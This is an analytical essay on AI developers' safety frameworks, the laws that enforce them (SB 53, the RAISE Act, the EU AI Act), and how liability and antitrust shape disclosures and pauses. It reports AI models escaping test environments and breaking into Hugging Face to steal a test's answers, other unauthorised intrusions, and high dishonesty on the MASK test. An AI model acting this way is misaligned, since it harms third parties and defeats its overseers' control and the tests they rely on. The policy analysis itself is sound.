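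Neither set of promises came with a penalty, nor did the accord that several developers signed with the White House in September 2026. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, handled its Seoul promise. Its first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders. A fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself. It included an unusually exact rule that xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the rule did not apply to models designed for coding. One of its later models scored 49 percent.

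Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that is critical of the companies, but anyone can check a numerical promise like xAI's against the published score. Most promises are harder to check. Companies have largely kept the promise to publish a framework, and the International AI Safety Report 2026, which she cites, found that twelve had published or updated one in 2025. It also found that outside assessments of whether they complied were still limited.

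### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that this covers five to eight companies. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk (full text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's control.

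The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, which precautions follow, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The company chooses the thresholds and precautions and can change them at any time, as long as it publishes any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. A company that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, though the Act does not specify how many violations one broken promise counts as.

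SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

California's legislators had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. Its successor, SB 53, originally included fines of up to $10 million and independent audits from 2030. Legislators cut the fines, removed the audits and added the good-faith exception to answer the bill's opponents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center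 for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found the same pattern in other states, where the strictest bills failed and bills that mirrored industry practice became law.

New York's RAISE Act was also scaled back. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. New York's attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

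The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show by other adequate means that it complies. OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025, CIO Dive reports. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

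The code also specifies more of a framework's content than SB 53 does. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the code, has sections in which a company justifies accepting the remaining risk, estimates when its models will reach higher risk tiers and explains how well its precautions work. A company can't easily leave these sections out, even if it fills them in badly.

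| Promise or law | What binds a developer | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nothing directly | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nothing directly | Nobody | None |
| SB 53, from January 2026 | Its own published framework, incident reports, ban on misleading statements | California's attorney general | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports | New York's attorney general | $1m for a first violation |
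| EU AI Act, with fines from August 2026 | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, with the code as one way to comply | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

### How a voluntary promise can count in court

A safety commitment that no statute covers can still matter in a lawsuit. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States because courts use them to decide what reasonable care is. They rely on a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care even though most tugboats didn't carry one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. Following common practice therefore does not excuse a company that neglects a cheap and obvious precaution.

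Kierans and colleagues apply this reasoning to a NIST document on generative AI, which suggests that developers "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. The leading developers have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and said they support shared standards. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without a plan to halt would be liable for the resulting damage, and that many developers are probably already in breach.

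That conclusion goes further than the tugboat case supports. The cost of a radio and the value of the cargo were both known, but nobody can price a plan to halt a model's development in the same way. NIST also lets companies apply its framework as best suits their needs. A claimant would still have to prove that the missing plan caused the injury. American courts generally let a jury consider a company's own rules but do not treat breaking them as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting rules stricter than the law. Kierans and colleagues accept that voluntary standards are evidence and do not automatically bind a court.

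SB 53 may strengthen this evidence. In its findings, California's legislature called the publication of safety frameworks "an industry best practice" and said safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The Act also preserves every existing right to sue. An injured person can't collect the $1 million penalty, but could cite a developer's breach of its own framework as evidence of carelessness.

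Safety promises could therefore gain legal weight as more developers make them, much as Gibson described for copyright licences. They can also lose it if a leading developer withdraws a promise and others follow, because a claimant will then find it harder to show that careful companies take that precaution.

Officials can also treat a safety promise as a deceptive statement under federal and state consumer protection laws, which prohibit companies from misleading their customers. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that the company used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded warnings about its dangers. These laws work best against statements of fact. If a company says it has tested a model for a certain danger and it hasn't, the statement is false. A company that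 promises to do something next year and later changes its mind has not necessarily lied, because it may have meant the promise when it made it. A statement such as "we may consult experts" is almost impossible to prove false. The threat of a deception claim therefore encourages accurate reports more than firm promises.

### How a penalty can make a promise vaguer

Suppose a developer can either promise to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold until a particular safeguard works, or make a hedged promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate". The firm promise is worth $20 million more in trust from customers and officials, but there is a 10 percent chance that keeping it will one day mean a delay that costs $500 million. Breaking it would cost $100 million in lost reputation, plus any fine.

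| Fine for breaking the promise | What the developer would do if the delay became necessary | Average cost of the firm promise | Net gain from firm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Break it and lose $100m | $10m | $10m |
| $1m | Break it and lose $101m | $10.1m | $9.9m |
| $600m | Keep it and lose $500m | $50m | −$30m |

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue is $600 million. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it would earn $1 million in less than half an hour.

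With the small fine, the developer makes the firm promise and breaks it when the delay becomes expensive. With the large fine, it would have to keep the promise, so it chooses the hedged version. No fine would lead it to make the firm promise and keep it, because the promise is worth $20 million and keeping it costs $50 million on average. If the delay cost only $150 million, keeping the promise would cost $15 million on average, and any fine above $50 million would lead the developer to make the firm promise and keep it.

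Penalties for breaking self-written promises help secure cheap precautions but discourage companies from promising expensive ones. To secure expensive precautions, a law would have to specify them itself, as the EU code partly does. A common rule could also reduce what a company loses by delaying, because its rivals would have to wait too. OpenAI later asked for a stricter SB 53.

### Anthropic's two documents

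When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed among the bill's requirements that companies would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". Anthropic first published its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Under that policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would put a stated safeguard in place or pause.

Shortly before the Act took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to cover SB 53 and other regulation. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it thought best practice should be. It also argued that the new law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew.

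Gallagher compared the two documents and found the compliance framework much thinner. It covers subjects such as how Anthropic protects its model weights and responds to incidents, but she writes that it attaches no binding precautions to the risk tiers it defines, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. The detailed promises stayed in the document that Anthropic called voluntary. Anthropic says it keeps the two separate because best practice changes faster than the law and may differ from it. That is a reasonable ground for having two documents, but legal exposure better explains why the legal one promises less about precautions than Anthropic was already promising in public.

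The separation may not fully hold up. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. A prosecutor could argue that a company can't choose which of its protocols the law covers. The law also bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, in any document. A company that left a promise on its website after deciding not to honour it could break that rule.

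Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Gallagher, it dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Anthropic added a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It revised the policy again on 2 April.

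The company's leaders gave competition as a reason. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Lawsuits put similar pressure on testing. A company that must stop if it finds a danger has a reason not to find it, even if the company wrote the rule itself.

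Legal exposure is a weaker explanation here. Anthropic had already placed the policy outside its SB 53 framework, so removing the pause did little to reduce its risk of a fine. The only legal motive that fits comes from the ban on misleading statements, which would have made it risky to leave a promise in the policy that the company no longer meant to keep. In 2024, before SB 53 existed, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. The example with the $500 million delay leads to the same result without any law.

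*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports and roadmaps. SB 53 would not stop them, because it lets a developer weaken even its official framework as long as the developer publishes a justification within 30 days.

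### OpenAI's framework before the law

OpenAI both loosened and tightened its policy before any of these laws applied to it. In April 2025 it rewrote its Preparedness Framework, which defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer evaluate how persuasive its models were, a risk on which recent models had reached "medium". OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, but added categories for models that might replicate themselves or hide their capabilities.

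OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would deal with persuasion through its other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Its *Preparedness Framework* explained that stronger models would need more planning and coordination, since the company could no longer rely on their limited abilities to keep them safe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online forum post comparing the old and new texts, welcomed the new categories and found that the revision had cleared up a "deeply confused" approach to misuse, but called for stronger security commitments.

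SB 53 was still a bill at the time, so fear of its penalties probably did not drive these changes. New technical understanding explains the added categories better than it explains the removal of persuasion tests. Removing those tests also saved OpenAI the work of meeting a standard its models were approaching.

One of the new categories was long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called it a research category, meaning the company was still developing ways to measure the risk and had set no formal threshold. Ten months later, OpenAI's defence against the first public accusation under SB 53 depended on that ability.

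### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of not following its own framework. The group said the framework required safeguards at the High level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

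OpenAI denied any violation and said it was "confident in our compliance" with safety laws, including SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which this model had not demonstrated. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

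OpenAI's own evidence was mixed. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the event, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It also had no evidence that the model was inclined to misbehave. The card also reports that a US government testing centre saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. That does not prove long-range autonomy, but it makes the company's confidence harder to justify.

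The good-faith exception in SB 53 would help OpenAI only against a charge of misleading the public. It does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so on that charge a court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and they must interpret SB 53 liberally. But judges are often reluctant to impose a penalty under an unclear rule. If they took that approach to safety frameworks, a company could protect itself from penalties by writing an unclear one.

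The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026. The dispute produced no ruling, so developers still don't know how precisely a framework must describe its conditions before the state can enforce them.

Gallagher describes a similar argument over Google's framework, in which the company promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and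 Gallagher suspects that the updated mode was already running on that model. Words such as "material" let the company decide for itself whether its promise applies.

### OpenAI's second document

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI (2026) said that the document would show how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the EU, and that the Preparedness Framework would continue to guide its approach to the most serious risks, including where it went beyond the law. In the new document, OpenAI named it as the company's official framework under SB 53 and made its legal department responsible for overseeing updates.

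| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous level of cyber capability | "Critical": OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3, with nearly the same definition: OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but makes no explicit promise to halt development |
| Manipulating people | Outside the framework since April 2025 | Included, but without fixed risk tiers |
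| Losing control of a model | Autonomy and related abilities are mostly research categories | Three tiers, mostly described as exploratory |

OpenAI left its strongest explicit promise, to halt development, out of the legal document. It wrote that it "may" approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but did not say what happens to development if the risk is unacceptable. Elsewhere it promised to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" and said it "may" ask outside experts for advice.

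The law also widened OpenAI's commitments. The EU code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it, so the commitment is still vague.

The firmest promises in the document are about things the law fixes. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once a year, publish important changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It will also draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code. Where the law leaves the choice to the company, the wording is mostly hedged. The published text suggests that enforcement makes promises firmer when the law sets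 a date or an action, and vaguer when the law enforces whatever the company chooses to write.

OpenAI said it published the second document to explain its compliance. It said the two documents have different purposes, since the Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science and does not depend on legal definitions. Legal exposure is another plausible reason. Three months earlier, the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking the law by departing from the Preparedness Framework, and the EU would soon be able to impose fines. Competition is a weaker explanation, because publishing a second document did not release OpenAI from any promise in the first.

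### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. In February OpenAI had told Johnston that the ability to operate autonomously was the missing condition for misalignment safeguards. After the models operated on their own for days, he asked where those safeguards were.

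OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level, and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Johnston acknowledged that the definition of Critical left room for argument. It requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough.

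On 4 August a group of states wrote to OpenAI about the breach. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) said the company had "failed to confirm" that its secure and isolated testing environment really was secure and isolated. A state without a law like SB 53 would have to rely on older powers, such as those against deceptive statements. Those powers apply most easily to factual claims, such as a company's description of its own safeguards.

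Three days later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model called Astra. By 18 August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. It was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework and tightening the limits on what models could access during tests.

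The pause was narrower than the promise to halt further development, but it went beyond anything OpenAI had explicitly promised in its legal document. OpenAI said it paused because it needed to contain its models, and the breach had given it new technical evidence that its existing controls were too weak. Legal pressure was also rising in the same weeks, with the states' letter and the start of the EU's power to impose fines, so the timing does not show how much each contributed to the decision. Competition would have discouraged a pause, since it gives rivals time to catch up.

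## Whether fear of lawsuits holds back disclosure and joint safety steps

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Regulators, state officials and campaign groups soon began to use these statements against the companies. The months that followed are therefore a test of the claim that legal uncertainty suppresses safety work. If the claim is right, companies should have disclosed less once they saw that their statements could be used against them, and fear of antitrust law should have stopped them from slowing down together.

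### A lawsuit that quotes the companies' warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

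Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the complaint and lists the practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: using AI to build ever more capable AI, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for interference with public health or safety.

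The nonprofits base much of their case on what executives have said. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark, made before OpenAI existed, that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

The Unfair Competition Law does not let private claimants collect damages, so these quotations cannot increase an award. They can help persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough to justify an order and that the companies knew about it. But a prediction about AI in general does not show that any particular practice breaks the law. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, and they say they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from an organisation in 2023. A day after the nonprofits sued, the companies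 had filed no response and no court had ruled on the case.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the opposite kind of statement. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state accuses the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. A company that replaced its warnings with reassurances would therefore escape one kind of claim but invite another, and could avoid both only by saying nothing.

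Company leaders still warn publicly about AI's risks. In August 2026, after Florida had sued, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*. The next month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He published a second essay on AI's risks 18 days after the nonprofits sued. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that new AI laws should not weaken tort liability, and that obeying them should not protect a company from being held responsible for harm.

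However, general warnings are weak evidence of candour. They draw attention to a company's products and support its requests for regulation, so executives have reasons to keep making them whatever their lawyers think. The theory that liability discourages record-keeping is about test results and internal reports, which are more specific than general warnings and more damaging in court.

### Disclosure after the break-ins

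The break-ins are better evidence, because the companies published details of their own failures. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and its September assessment covered four of these incidents.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, then asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It did so because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts a Euronews report. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that the same blog cites.

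*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, said the decision might slip into January.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the break-ins, because it exempts some research. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it would fit an unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released when the model attacked Hugging Face. Both companies had therefore volunteered information to a regulator that may have had no power over part of what they described.

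Anthropic and OpenAI kept disclosing after the first reports. On 1 September Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its training and testing because of the incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies also agreed to outside reviews by METR. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that another model had escaped its test environment, although Florida was already suing it and a group of states had written to it about the first escape. In November, with the European and American inquiries under way, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the second escape and the controls it added afterwards.

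The Midas Project had used OpenAI's own safety documents against it over GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI still announced its doubts about Astra six months later.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic published only a redacted version of its August risk report. METR, which saw some of the missing material, wrote in October that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested. Anthropic could have withheld them because of legal risk, but security and trade secrets are equally plausible reasons. The companies have not published their replies to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers made those replies more guarded than the original reports.

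Break-ins are also unusually hard to hide. Suppose announcing an incident leads to inquiries and claims costing $100 million, while hiding it and being found out would cost $400 million. A developer that cared only about money would announce the incident if the chance of discovery was above 25 percent. When a model has entered another company's servers, that company can find the traces, so the chance is probably high. An alarming result from an internal test may leave no trace outside the developer, in which case staying silent would cost the developer less. California also requires developers to report the most serious incidents.

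The record since July therefore shows that lawsuits and inquiries did not stop companies from reporting harm to outsiders. It is much weaker evidence about whether companies disclose dangers that only their own staff have seen, where the theory predicts the greatest effect. If they disclosed fewer of those dangers, mainly employees and outside evaluators with access to internal records would be able to tell.

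### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law is meant to make companies compete. If four developers each planned to release a better model in March but agreed to wait until September, their customers would pay the same price for older models for six more months. A company that delayed alone would risk losing customers to a rival, but the agreement removes that risk.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* how American courts would approach a pause agreement between AI labs. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a promise by rivals to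 stop developing and releasing products looks much like one.

Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks that a court might be more sympathetic to developers, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

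Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. Notifying each other, checking that everyone has stopped and punishing those that haven't would make a pause more effective, but would also help a claimant prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

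A company that loses an antitrust case in the United States owes three times the harm it caused. Suppose four developers with 40 million paying subscribers between them agree to delay their models by six months, and a court finds that the delay made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less each month. The harm would be $480 million and the award $1.44 billion. Each company could be liable for the whole award.

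### The subscribers' suit and the request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let the companies talk without officials in the room (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

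Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start work. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in AI companies' safety, and a company can do much of that alone. Amodei needed the waiver for discussions between rivals, including about how fast they should go.

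Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on 12 September, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable.

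The suit's main weakness is that publicly supporting an idea is not necessarily agreeing to carry it out. Altman, for example, tied his support to a federal framework that did not exist. The subscribers also accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Even so, the fear of antitrust claims has some basis, since a few public statements were enough to prompt this one.

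The complaint also cites a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement helps the subscribers as a sign of early coordination, but it equally supports the view that competition, not antitrust law, was preventing a slowdown.

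The request for an exemption found little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, though Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that other senators had tried to include one in the annual defence bill. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that protect leading companies from new rivals.

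These critics were making a version of the bargaining-power argument, that companies use an unclear rule to ask for a favourable one. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A leader gains more than its followers from an agreement that keeps everyone in place. That is a good reason to distrust an exemption the companies write for themselves, but it doesn't show whether current law prevents a useful agreement.

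Antitrust specialists mostly think that antitrust law leaves developers some room to cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers can already do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would still help. One opposed an exemption but conceded that the lack of one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct due to fear of legal risk". Another warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, doubted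 that agencies could legally weigh safety against competition.

Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A letter would reassure a company about the department, but it would not prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing, so the subscribers could still have brought their case. General guidance is also out of date. The agencies last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, withdrew them in December 2024 and were preparing new ones in 2026.

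### What the companies did alone

While this argument continued, both companies slowed parts of their work without an agreement.

| Period in 2026 | Company | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Break-ins during tests |
| August | OpenAI | Paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Safeguards needed strengthening |
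| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Higher standard of security and alignment |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports Anthropic's summer pauses, and *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of OpenAI's September pause. Amodei announced the later delay on 30 November, saying it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A lawyer would have good reason to want that statement while regulators were asking about earlier incidents, but a company preparing to sell shares would also want to reassure investors.

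None of these steps needed a waiver, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements. They show that antitrust law did not prevent companies from slowing down alone, but nobody had claimed that it did. To see what they reveal about a joint pause, suppose that a developer faces these gains and losses, in millions of dollars, compared with everyone continuing as before:

| | Rivals pause | Rivals continue |
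|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 200 | −300 |
| **Developer continues** | 400 | 0 |

The developer gains 200 if everyone pauses, because a disaster becomes less likely. But each company does better by continuing, whether or not its rivals pause, so nobody pauses. An informal understanding would not help, since each company would gain by breaking it. A binding agreement with inspections would help, but that is the kind most likely to violate antitrust law.

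Legal uncertainty can strongly discourage a joint pause. If four developers split the $1.44 billion award from the earlier example equally, each would owe $360 million, and a pause would be worth the risk unless the chance of losing in court was above about 56 percent. For a developer that feared having to pay the whole award, that threshold would fall to about 14 percent. An exemption would remove this risk, but the companies would still need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

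After a break-in, continuing to train a model that the company cannot contain might be worse for the company than falling behind. That probably explains the pauses in the summer and in September better than any change in the law. Fortune reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' July statement instead. But it also quotes a commentator, whom many believe to work at OpenAI, who wanted the next pause to come before "any absurd loss of control events", which implies that this pause came after one.

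Lawsuits may even have encouraged OpenAI's September pause. Florida had asked a judge that month to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that OpenAI said it had paused training after the state's filing and would wait for further safeguards. The second escape explains the pause more directly, but Florida's request gave OpenAI another reason to show that it could restrain itself.

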